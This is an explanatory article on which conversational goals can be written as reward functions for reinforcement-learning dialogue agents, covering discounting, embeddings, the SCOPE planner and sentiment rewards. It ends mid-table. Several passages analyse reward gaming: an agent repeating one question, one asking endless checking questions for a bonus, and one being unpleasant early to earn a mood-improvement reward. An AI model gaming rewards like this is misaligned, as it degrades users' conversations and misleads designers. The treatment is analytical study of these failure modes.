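# Which conversational goals can be written as reward functions for dialogue agents

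## Dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person, in writing or by voice. Some agents do a job, such as booking cinema tickets, while others mainly provide company. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained dialogue agents with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designer has to supply the reward function, which is the rule that determines each reward.

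Some conversational goals are easy to write as reward functions. A designer who wants long conversations can give the agent one point per turn. When the goal is for the user to leave correctly informed, it is not obvious what to count, or whether any count would work. Whether a goal can be written as a reward function depends on what the function can take as input and how the rewards add up.

### States, actions and replies

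The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. In their survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) define it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor. The dialogue system is the agent and the user is its environment. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

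*Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines the parts of the reinforcement learning problem for a chat model.

- The state s is the dialogue history: everything both parties have said so far, ending with the user's latest message.
- The action a is the agent's next utterance.
- The transition comes from the user, whose reply the agent can influence but not control. Old history plus utterance plus reply makes the new state s′.
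- The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number for that turn. It can depend on the history, on the agent's utterance and on the reply.

Other papers formulate the problem slightly differently. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats appending new text to old as a fixed operation and puts all the uncertainty into the incoming text, which is equivalent. *Hista and Numca* (2026) differs more substantially because it counts each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The next state is then certain, and the only reward arrives when the text ends. That suits a model writing one answer to one question, but it doesn't account for a user who replies, so the turn is the better unit for conversational goals.

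Using the whole conversation history as the state became practical only fairly recently. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, describe NJFun, an early-2000s telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. They call a full transcript an "obvious but impractical" choice of state, because they had only 311 training conversations to learn from. They reduced each conversation to seven features, such as which detail the system was asking about and how confident the speech recogniser was, which left 62 possible states. The system had a choice of two actions in 42 of those states, which still allowed 2^42 (over four trillion) different policies. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, kept the last two turns. Current language models can read the full transcript, which matters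 for rewards as well as for behaviour, because a reward based on only the last two turns cannot credit the agent for remembering something from ten turns earlier.

Even a full transcript leaves out some of what affects a conversation's outcome. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained sales agents for a food-delivery company against a user simulator, a program that plays the customer. Each simulated customer has a profile with three to six private worries about money, effort or risk. The simulator uses this profile to produce every reply and the final decision to accept or refuse, but the agent never sees it. The conversation can still be modelled as a decision process, because the agent can learn how customers who talk in a certain way tend to respond. But the worries are part of the situation, meaning everything outside the text exchanged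 that bears on a goal, and the agent can only guess at them.

### Policy, return and discounting

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; it may name one action or give probabilities to several. The return is the sum of rewards over a conversation:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so the value halves each turn at γ = 0.5 and stays the same at γ = 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the ways the user might respond.

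*End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a movie-booking agent trained with a reward of +15 for a successful dialogue, 0 for a failed one, and −1 for every turn. Suppose a user wants two seats for tomorrow, and the agent asks which city on turn one. On turn two, it can either book the most likely showing or read the details back and then book on turn three. As a hypothetical, assume the immediate booking is right 60% of the time and the checked one 90%.

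A successful checked booking earns −1, −1 and then +14, the bonus less the cost of the turn. With γ = 1 the return is 12. With γ = 0.9 it is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 14 = 9.44. A failed one earns −1 three times. Averaging successes and failures gives the expected returns:

| Discount factor γ | Book on turn two | Check, then book on turn three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

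Checking earns the higher return unless γ falls below 0.72, when acting without checking earns more. The user, the task and the rewards are the same in every row, so the discount factor is part of how the designer defines the goal, even if it looks like a technical setting. In practice, γ is often set to 1, which removes discounting. Singh and colleagues did this for NJFun and found that reasonable choices of γ made no difference to what the system learned. Two 2026 papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one on token-level training, also set γ to 1.

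The example also shows why agents should look ahead. On turn two the hasty booking has an expected immediate reward of +8, and the checking question costs 1. An agent that compared only these two numbers would never check anything. Chen and colleagues call such agents myopic. The remedy is to choose the action that maximises the average, over possible replies, of

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

where V(s′), the value of the next state, is the best expected return obtainable from there on.

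### Embeddings

A reward that counts turns needs only the transcript. Rewards that concern meaning usually need an embedding, which is a list of real numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network learns to give related texts nearby vectors, so the distance between vectors can be used to measure difference in meaning. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The space containing these vectors is called the semantic space.

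An utterance embedding represents one message, while a history embedding represents the conversation up to some moment. The message "Yes, that's fine" has the same utterance embedding whether the user has just agreed to a ticket price or to the closing of a bank account, but a good history embedding puts those two moments far apart. Li and colleagues used both kinds in their chatbot. They encoded the last two turns together as the agent's state, and they compared the vectors of single turns to penalise the agent for repeating itself. Chen and colleagues embed the whole conversation and plan the agent's replies in that embedding space.

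A history embedding compresses a conversation of any length into a fixed-size vector. Gao and colleagues report that this made long inputs difficult for encoders of the time. One response was a two-level network, in which the lower level encodes the words within each turn and the upper level encodes the sequence of turns. A better encoder preserves more of the conversation but cannot add information missing from it, so two conversations with identical wording have the same embedding even if the users' circumstances differ.

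### Goal, reward function and proxy

The goal is what the designer wants the conversation to achieve, whether or not anyone can compute it. The reward function is a computable rule for scoring the dialogue. A proxy is something the rule measures in place of the goal because the two usually occur together.

NJFun is an early example of a dialogue system trained with a clearly defined reward. The researchers gave each caller a task, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The system scored +1 if it searched its database for exactly that activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise. After training, task completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The trained system did not do significantly better on any of the five ratings in a survey of callers. Their stated willingness to use NJFun regularly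 went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale, a difference well within chance.

The reward measured task completion directly but was only a proxy for caller satisfaction. Completion improved without any visible effect on satisfaction, though only 21 people tested the trained system, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Singh and colleagues were open about having optimised only completion, and had no prior expectation about the ratings.

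The researchers could score completion because they had written the tasks themselves. *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) could also score it because it used simulated users. The simulator generates a goal, such as three tickets for a particular film tomorrow, and hides it from the agent. When the conversation ends, the environment checks whether the agent has booked a film and whether the booking meets the user's constraints. In both cases, the correct outcome is specified outside the dialogue. When a member of the public calls to book a ticket, there is no such specification, and the transcript may not show whether the booking was the one they had in mind.

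*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this gap between what a designer wants and what the reward measures. It describes a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice faces two questions: what the task is, and what signal will get Bob to do it. The paper treats reward as an answer to the second question, so one can ask how good an answer it is.

The reward hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in the field, holds that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Checking whether a reward function can express a task requires a definition of the task that does not mention reward. Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which in dialogue are whole conversations. The orderings may be partial, leaving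 some pairs uncompared. A reward function realises the task if the returns it produces respect the set or the ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, action and next state) can realise.

They also distinguish two uses of reward, following earlier work by Sorg. Reward can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. Zhang and colleagues keep these uses separate in their sales agents. The only reward in their decision process comes at the end, +1 for acceptance or −1 for refusal. During training, the simulator also reports after each turn whether the customer has become more or less willing, and the learning method uses those reports to assign credit for the outcome to individual turns.

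It is riskier to use rewards both to define the task and to hint at how to do it. Suppose the designer of the ticket agent adds +2 for every checking question, to help it learn that checking is useful. After the turn penalty, each question adds a net +1 to the total reward. With no discounting, the best policy is to keep asking until just before the turn limit and then book. The designer meant the bonus as a hint, but the agent will treat it as part of the task because it is trained to maximize the sum of all rewards.

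### From ticket booking to open-ended chat

Reinforcement learning entered dialogue research through systems with narrow tasks, and Gao and colleagues count NJFun among the early ones. Those systems assumed a small number of states and that the system always knew which one it was in. From 2000 on, other researchers dropped the second assumption and had the system keep a probability for each thing the user might want, which made exact solutions computationally intractable. Neural networks then replaced the hand-built parts. The 2017 film-booking agent succeeded with 90% of its simulated users, against 41% for a rule-based agent, when neither had to cope with misunderstood input. All these systems had a signal for whether the dialogue had succeeded, which open-ended chat lacks. When Li, Monroe and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to open-ended chat in 2016, the agent could say any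 sentence, and no record existed of what the user had come for. They rewarded replies that were easy to answer, added something new and fitted what came before, and described these rewards as "heuristic approximations" to the marks of a good conversation. Makers of commercial chatbots used a simpler measure. Microsoft optimised its companion XiaoIce for the expected number of turns per session, which designers of booking systems try to keep low.

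The same count can therefore serve opposite goals, and a reward function alone does not show which goal it serves, if any. The analysis has to start with the goal. A goal is expressible on a given representation of the conversation if some reward function on that representation ranks conversations as the goal does.

Ranking policies correctly places stricter requirements on a reward function than ranking conversations correctly. In the ticket agent example, without discounting, cutting the success bonus from 15 to 3 leaves the order of the four possible outcomes unchanged: quick success, slow success, quick failure, slow failure. But the expected return is now −0.2 for the hasty policy and −0.3 for the careful one, so the hasty policy ranks higher, reversing the earlier order. This happens because expected return depends on how far apart the outcomes' rewards are, as well as on their order.

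The representation matters just as much. Suppose the goal is that the agent should not ask the same question twice. If the state is the full transcript, the reward function can subtract a point whenever a question repeats an earlier one. This is impossible if the reward depends only on an embedding of the agent's current utterance. Take two questions, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B). Ranking A-then-B above A-then-A requires r(B) > r(A), but ranking B-then-A above B-then-B requires r(A) > r(B).

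## Rewards computed on continuous representations of utterances

A language model writes its reply one word at a time, and early attempts to train chat agents by reinforcement learning treated each word as an action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes two difficulties with this. The first is the number of possible actions. The paper's model had 20,000 words to choose from at every step, compared with tens of actions in an Atari game, and a ten-word reply is one of about 10^43 possible sequences. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which actions earned a reward. When a conversation goes well because the agent didn't repeat itself over several turns, word-level training has to credit individual words, even though no single word was responsible.

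### Choosing what to say before choosing the words

Saleh and colleagues used a two-level chat model that makes one decision about each utterance before choosing its words. The upper level takes the conversation so far as input and outputs a normal distribution over vectors. The model draws one vector, which the lower level turns into words. The researchers treated the vector as an action. After a conversation with a high reward, training made similar vectors more likely and also adjusted the probabilities of the words. This is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent makes broad choices and another fills in the details.

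The agent practised against a fixed copy of itself, with three turns for each side. Utterance-level training did about as well as word-level training on rewards for low toxicity and positive sentiment. It did better on a penalty for repeating words from earlier turns and on a reward for staying close in meaning to the other speaker's message. Saleh and colleagues say this is probably because toxicity and sentiment depend mostly on word choice, while repetition is easier to control at the level of the whole utterance. Word-level training scored higher only on a reward for asking questions, because the agent learned to ask the same question over and over. People who chatted with that agent rated the conversation's quality 2.39 out of 7, compared with 3.27 for the utterance-level agent trained on the same reward.

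The reward for closeness in meaning, an early example of a reward computed on embeddings, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two speakers' messages. The utterance-level agent earned more of this reward than the word-level agent, but people gave it a lower rating for how well its replies followed from their messages (2.22 against 2.73). With all five rewards combined, the utterance-level agent's four human ratings added up to 14.49 out of 28, slightly more than the 14.27 for the same model before reinforcement learning.

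Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, reduced the number of choices further. Their system encodes the conversation as a vector and passes it to several "experts", which are versions of one language model that draw from different regions of the same vector space. One expert tends to ask questions and another to sound joyful. Each proposes a reply, and a dialogue manager trained by reinforcement learning picks one, so it has only as many actions as there are experts. The reward was a weighted sum of the sentiment of the user's latest message (weight 0.75) and its rise over the user's earlier messages (0.25). In simulated conversations of at most five turns, the best manager reached an average user-sentiment score of 0.12 (standard deviation 0.15), and an agent trained with Saleh and colleagues' method reached 0.05 (standard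 deviation 0.11). Given that spread, the difference is weak evidence that the manager is better.

Both systems made decisions using vectors, but they computed every reward except the similarity score from text, using classifiers or counts. Those text-based rewards can't be computed if the agent plans ahead without writing any text.

### How SCOPE plans in semantic space

Chen and colleagues developed the planning method SCOPE to avoid shortsighted replies. An agent can look ahead by having a second language model play the user and write out possible continuations, but in their tests one simulated continuation took 16.6 seconds on average. SCOPE instead simulates the continuation in five steps, as a series of jumps between points in semantic space.

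1. **Embed the conversation.** A function f maps the dialogue history s to a vector of 4,096 numbers. Chen and colleagues take this vector from the second-last layer of Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. They represent a candidate reply a by the displacement it causes, f(s + a) − f(s), where s + a is the history with the reply added.
2. **Learn how conversations move.** One network predicts the displacement that a chatbot's reply is likely to cause, and another predicts where the user's answer will take the conversation next. Both learn from a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Users can answer in many ways, so the networks have to produce varied predictions. One version of SCOPE uses an ensemble of separately trained networks. The other uses a mixture density network, which outputs a blend of 256 normal distributions.
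3. **Learn a score for each point.** The researchers label stretches of conversation with the quantity they care about, such as the total length of the user's messages. They then train a regressor F_R, a network that estimates this quantity from the embedding, by minimising the squared error.
4. **Turn scores into rewards.** The reward for a turn is the change in score, F_R(new point) − F_R(old point).
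5. **Search.** A language model proposes five replies, and SCOPE explores what might follow each one using Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a branch that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried, draws a new point from the transition model, continues to a fixed depth, and updates its estimates with the return it found. When the time runs out, the agent sends the reply with the highest estimated return.

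The fourth step limits what the reward can measure. Without discounting, the scores at intermediate points cancel:

[F_R(v₁) − F_R(v₀)] + [F_R(v₂) − F_R(v₁)] + … + [F_R(v₅) − F_R(v₄)] = F_R(v₅) − F_R(v₀)

The return therefore depends only on where the conversation starts and ends. Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which brings back some dependence on the route. Over five turns the return becomes

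0.10 F_R(v₁) + 0.09 F_R(v₂) + 0.08 F_R(v₃) + 0.07 F_R(v₄) + 0.66 F_R(v₅) − F_R(v₀)

with the final point still carrying about two thirds of the weight. This suits a reward for the length of the user's replies, provided F_R can read the running total from the embedding. If the designer instead wants to penalise every visit to a certain topic, the embedding has to keep a record of those visits after the conversation has moved on.

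### Results with simulated users

Chen and colleagues tested two rewards: the number of tokens in the user's replies, and harmlessness, measured as the negative of Llama Guard 2's harmfulness score for the conversation. They ran five-turn conversations from 100 conversation starters, with a language model from Mistral playing the user. With three seconds of planning per turn, SCOPE lengthened the user's replies by a total of about 150 tokens per conversation. Longer replies don't necessarily mean that the user is more engaged.

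They also ran 100 starters from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that the transition model had not seen in training. The comparison included two simpler ways to choose among the five replies. The "zero-step" method scores the replies themselves and picks the longest or safest. The "one-step" method simulates five user answers to each reply and picks the reply with the best average score. The table gives each method's gain over picking a reply at random.

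| Method | Extra user tokens | Gain in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-step | −72 | 18 |
| One-step | 37 | −11 |
| SCOPE, 2 seconds | 122 | 29 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | 148 | 41 |

The simulated user said less when the agent chose the longest reply than when it chose a reply at random. Looking one turn ahead helped with length but not with harmlessness, where it scored −11 with an uncertainty of 14.5.

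SCOPE also did better with one second of planning than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds, hence the claim that it plans 70 times faster. It took 0.18 seconds to simulate one continuation, about 92 times less than a language model took to write one. The speed-up matters because a user won't wait a minute for each reply. No real users took part, so the experiments don't show how well the planner would anticipate people's answers.

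### Good predictions with the wrong score

Chen and colleagues did not need to train a regressor for the harmlessness reward, because the last layer of Llama Guard 2 already computes the harmfulness score from the embedding's 4,096 numbers. The score is a weighted sum w · v, where v is the embedding and w is a fixed list of weights. Length is not defined as a function of the embedding, so they had to train a regressor, F_R, for the length reward.

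Even so, harmfulness caused trouble during planning, because the mixture density network predicted the next point well but the harmfulness score at the predicted point was often wrong. This can happen because the standard training objective weights errors equally in all directions, while the score depends only on the direction of w. Suppose a prediction misses the true point by a distance of 10, entirely in that direction. The researchers rescaled each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the average point has a mean squared error of about 1 per coordinate. The error for this prediction is only 100/4096, or about 0.024, but its harmfulness score is off by ten times the length of w, which could easily change which reply looks safest.

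The researchers fixed this by adding a second term to the training objective, which penalised errors in the predicted harmfulness score. This makes the transition model depend on the reward, so a designer who switches to a new reward may have to retrain the model. Chen and colleagues describe SCOPE as working with any reward function, but this is true only of the search procedure.

### What Proposition A.1 establishes

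Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument that planning in semantic space finds the same replies as planning with text. Their Proposition A.1 assumes that f is bijective, meaning that every conversation has its own point and every point belongs to some conversation. It also assumes that reward and transition functions exist on the points and agree with the original functions on the text. Under these assumptions, a reply is optimal in the text problem exactly when its embedding is optimal in the semantic one. The proof substitutes the new functions for the original ones in the equation for the best action.

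Taken literally, the first assumption is false. There are finitely many conversations below any given length and infinitely many points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so most points belong to no conversation. The proof works without this half of the assumption if the planner visits only points that belong to conversations. It still needs f to be injective, meaning that two different conversations never share a point.

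If f is injective, the assumption about rewards and transitions adds nothing, because one can always define the reward at a point as the reward of the conversation it came from, and define transitions the same way. The proposition then reduces to the claim that renaming states doesn't change which action is best. That is true, but it doesn't show that a real embedding maps different conversations to different points, or that a network could learn the new functions from data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may lose information and that the learned models may be imperfect, and they rely on the experiments to show that the method works anyway.

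### An exact test for a single goal

Most goals also don't require an injective embedding. If two conversations differ only in whether the user wrote "OK" or "okay", an embedding could map both to the same point without affecting any goal that ignores spelling. Which conversations the embedding must keep distinct depends on the goal.

Call a dialogue history together with its situation a case. Let g(x) be the value that the goal assigns to case x, and let f(x) be the embedding of its dialogue history. The goal can be written as a function of the embedding if and only if

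whenever f(x) = f(y), g(x) = g(y).

A goal g can be written as a reward function r on embeddings exactly when g takes the same value on all cases that share an embedding. If g(x) = r(f(x)), where f(x) is the embedding of case x, then two cases with the same embedding get the same value because r has the same input for both. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each embedding v that occurs, let r(v) be the value g takes on cases with that embedding, and let r be zero everywhere else. Then r(f(x)) = g(x) for every case x. If the goal only ranks cases from best to worst, the condition is that cases with the same embedding tie.

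A goal cannot be written as a reward function on an embedding that discards information the goal depends on. Suppose the embedding f averages the vectors of the words in a message, and an agent is negotiating over three hats worth 2 points each to it. It might say "You take one hat and I take two", which would earn it 4 points, or "I take one hat and you take two", which would earn it 2. The two sentences contain the same words, so their averages are identical, and any reward function on this embedding must give both deals the same reward. A reward function on an embedding that preserves word order could distinguish them.

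A regressor trained on such an embedding with squared error learns the average value of the cases at each point. If 80% of the training examples at the shared point are the better deal, worth 4, and the rest are the worse deal, worth 2, the regressor learns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. This may look accurate on held-out data with the same mixture, but an agent that always proposes the worse deal also receives a reward of 3.6 for a deal worth 2. Training the agent changes how often each deal occurs, so an average that was right beforehand can become wrong.

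Goals that depend on the situation can fail the test on every embedding, since identical wording always gives the same point.

### The same requirement for transitions

A planner also has to predict what happens next, and SCOPE bases that prediction only on the current point and the proposed reply. So, for the planner, histories that share an embedding must also give the same probability of moving to each next point after any given embedded reply.

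Together with the condition on rewards, this is enough for exact planning. Let V_k(s) be the best expected return from history s with k turns left. With no turns left it is zero for every history. Now suppose that V_k takes one value on all histories that share an embedding. The value of a reply with k + 1 turns left is the average of

R(s, a, s′) + γV_k(s′)

over the user's possible answers. Group the answers by the point they lead to. Histories with the same embedding have the same probability of reaching each point and earn the same reward for getting there, so the average comes out the same for all of them. If they also offer the same choice of embedded replies, their best replies match. V_{k+1} therefore takes one value on these histories too, and the argument repeats for as many turns as needed.

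An embedding can satisfy the condition on rewards and still lose information needed to predict transitions. Suppose the goal is to get long replies, and two users have written 200 tokens each. One of them mentioned early on that she has to leave at six, and it is now five to six. If the embedding has dropped that remark, the two histories may map to the same point, and F_R can correctly return 200 for both. Say an open question would get 40 tokens from the user who can stay and 5 from the one about to leave, while a yes-or-no question would get 15 from either. If both kinds of user are equally common, the transition model predicts an average of 22.5 tokens for the open question. The planner therefore asks both users the open question, although the yes-or-no question would get a longer reply from the user who is leaving.

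A planner can work with less information if the histories it confuses call for the same reply. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about errors in their models, which do no harm as long as the best reply still ranks first. This helps to explain why SCOPE performed well with an imperfect transition model, but whether the best reply still ranks first depends on the replies being compared.

### Are hidden states injective?

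In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chat models. The embedding they consider is the hidden state at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. They prove that different prompts give different embeddings with probability one, even though the embeddings have a fixed size.

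The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random initial weights, and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. It also requires every component of the network to be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and random initial weights fall in such a set with probability zero. They show that the distance is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. Someone can still deliberately build a model that gives different prompts the same vector, for example by giving two words the same input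 vector.

They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs), no two had the same last-token vector in any model they tested. They then recovered prompts from hidden states, using an algorithm that works through the text from left to right and tries words at each position until the resulting hidden state matches the observed one. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small without error.

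*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) draws on the result and treats a stored hidden state as a functionally lossless copy of the user's text. Any goal that depends only on the transcript passes the exact test on such an embedding, because no two transcripts map to the same point. The condition on transitions holds for the same reason. Llama Guard 2 is a decoder-only model, so the theorem plausibly applies to SCOPE's embedding if that embedding is the hidden state at the last token.

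This removes one objection to rewards on embeddings, that compression must have lost the information, but it does not show that a usable reward function exists. The function r in the exact test can be anything, including one that searches every possible conversation for the one with the given embedding and then scores its text. With the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, there are about 10^102 strings of 20 tokens to search. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid such a search because their algorithm uses the hidden states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the states at every position, and describes the remaining difficulty as computational, since there is only one correct answer.

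The theorem also assumes that coordinates are real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer that stores 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each can represent at most 2^65,536 different vectors. With about 128,000 possible tokens, the number of possible strings exceeds this limit once they are longer than roughly 3,900 tokens, so some strings must share a vector and the guarantee no longer covers every possible input. Most of those strings are gibberish, though, and real conversations may never share a vector.

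### Missing information and information that is hard to extract

Two conversations can have different embeddings and still be hard to tell apart in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found a minimum distance of 0.62 between final-layer vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose two conversations this far apart differ in a single word, and that word should change the agent's reward by 2 points. A reward function that scores both correctly has to change by 2 over a distance of 0.62. In the first layer the minimum distance was 0.001, so the function would have to be hundreds of times steeper.

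Small errors then become a problem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that two vectors in a set can merge only if errors reach half the smallest distance between any two of them. In the example, an error of 0.31 in the transition model is enough to put the predicted point as close to the wrong conversation as to the right one. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits.

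His tests also suggest that longer texts may be harder to separate. For the hardest pairs, the distance between vectors per differing token shrank as the prompts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between vectors in GPT-2 levelled off as prompts got longer. These findings are compatible because longer prompts can differ in more tokens, which lowers the distance per token even if the total distance stays the same. For a dialogue agent, the concern is that two long histories that differ by a single important word may be hard to separate.

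Planning requires a reward function that also gives sensible values at points that are not embeddings of real conversations. The transition model outputs points in a continuous space, and almost none of them are the embedding of any conversation. Injectivity does not solve this problem. The exact test places no constraint on r at those points, so a function that is correct on every real conversation could return meaningless values during a search. This requirement makes a regressor's failure hard to interpret, because the embedding may lack the information or may contain it in a form that the regressor could not learn from the available examples.

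Training a representation for the task can make information easier to extract from it. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) describes this approach for agents that negotiate over books, hats and balls. Replacing "one" with "two" in an offer barely changes the wording but can greatly change the reward. Yarats and Lewis therefore trained a code for each message to predict the next message and the final deal, rather than to reproduce the message's own words. Their agent averaged 6.75 points against a standard word-by-word agent, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. A version of their agent without this training averaged 4.68.

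Their codes are discrete, with 50 possible values for each set of items, so they necessarily discard a lot of information. A polite offer and a rude one that lead to the same deal may well get the same code. That does no harm if the goal is to win the negotiation. But if the designer later wants the agent to be polite too, no reward function computed on those codes can score the two offers differently.

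## User sentiment and excitement

Sentiment is how positive or negative a feeling is, and excitement is how aroused it is, from calm to agitated. Psychologists call these valence and arousal. A reply can be high on one and low on the other:

| | Calm | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "That's a relief, thank you." | "I got the job!!!" |
| Negative | "Never mind, I'll give up on it." | "That's the third time you've asked me!" |

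An agent rewarded for user excitement earns reward for angry replies as well as delighted ones. If it is rewarded for positive sentiment instead, it earns reward even when the user is relieved and hardly excited.

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) uses one label for excitement and other positive sentiment. Shi and Yu took 50 recorded calls to a bus-information service and marked 517 of the callers' turns as negative, neutral or positive. They defined positive as "excitement or other positive feelings" and counted anger as negative, however agitated the caller was. Only 10 turns were positive, while 254 were neutral and 253 were negative. Shi and Yu note that people rarely show excitement towards an automated service. Turns from quietly satisfied callers were probably marked neutral.

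They trained a classifier on these labels and used its probabilities to reward individual turns:

−5P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10P(positive)

With so few positive examples, P(positive) is likely to stay near zero, and the formula then reduces to roughly −1 − 4P(negative). Despite its large bonus for excitement, the formula then mainly penalizes annoyance. The agent loses about 1 point on a neutral turn and up to 5 on a turn that annoys the caller.

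Shi and Yu combined this with a conventional task reward of +20 for success and −10 for failure. Their best version raised the success rate from 92.4% to 94.3% and shortened the calls. However, the callers were simulated, and the simulator found a matching reaction in the recordings for only 36% of turns. For the rest, it used fixed penalties, such as −2.5 for a repeated question. The experiment therefore shows that penalising what usually annoys callers can help an agent finish its task, but not that callers end up happier.

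### Turning emoji predictions into a reward

An agent that chats in writing has no tone of voice to go on. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a neural network that learned from a huge number of tweets to predict which emojis they contained. Given a message, DeepMoji outputs a probability for each of 64 common emojis. The researchers assigned every emoji a weight according to how positive it is, and the reward is the weighted sum

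r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

where pᵢ is the probability of emoji i and wᵢ is its weight.

The example below uses invented numbers and assigns all the probability to four emojis. The excitement weights were added to show that the same classifier could supply a reward for arousal.

| Emoji | Sentiment weight | Excitement weight | Probability for "Haha, that's great" | Probability for "You already asked me that!" |
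|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinning face | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Thumbs up | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rolling eyes | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Angry face | −1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The sentiment reward for "Haha, that's great" is 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.375, and the complaint scores −0.675. The excitement weights reverse the order, with the cheerful reply scoring 0.57 and the complaint 0.74.

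Jaques and colleagues also used a sentiment-transition reward, reasoning that a user's mood should improve during a conversation. A conversation passes if the user's most positive message comes after their most negative one. For example, a conversation in which the user's messages score −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 passes, but one with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 fails because the most positive message came first, even though the user sounded happy throughout. An agent could earn the reward by being unpleasant at the start and then relenting.

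### Whose sentiment to reward

A sentiment classifier can score any text, so the designer has to choose which text to score. The easiest choice is the agent's own message, but the agent controls every word of it and can get the highest score by being cheerful, whatever the user has just told it.

Scoring the user's next message is closer to what most designers want. It requires real users or a record of how users replied, and the agent can influence the score only indirectly.

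In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict how the user would feel about a reply and rewarded the agent with that prediction, a method they call sentiment look-ahead. Human evaluators rated the resulting model above the baselines for empathy, relevance and fluency. The predictor can score any reply the agent tries in training, with no user present. But when it wrongly scores a reply highly, the agent gets as much reward as it would for a reply that would really please someone.

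### Eight rewards compared

The 2019 study by Jaques and colleagues based its rewards on real people's reactions. The researchers put more than 40 chat models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user message and agent response, and trained new agents entirely from this log. Because the log included the users' replies, the researchers could define a reward afterwards, compute it for every exchange, and train an agent on it.

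Learning from a fixed log carries a particular risk. The agent may overestimate the value of sentences that nobody ever tried, and it has no way to find out that they are bad. The researchers therefore used a KL penalty, which is a cost for moving away from the word probabilities of the original language model. The agent maximises

E[total reward]/c − KL(agent ‖ original model)

where c sets the balance between the two terms. The KL term is the average of log(π/p) summed over the agent's words, where π is the probability the trained agent gives a word and p is the probability the original model gave it. If the original model would choose a word 1% of the time and the trained agent chooses it 50% of the time, each use costs log 50, or about 3.9. With c = 2, as in the study, that word has to bring in almost 8 points of extra reward to be worth using so often.

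The researchers trained eight agents, each on a single reward and all with the KL penalty. They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to chat with the agents in the study for at least three turns. The raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35.

| Reward | What earned it | Quality | Total (95% margin) |
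|---|---|---|---|
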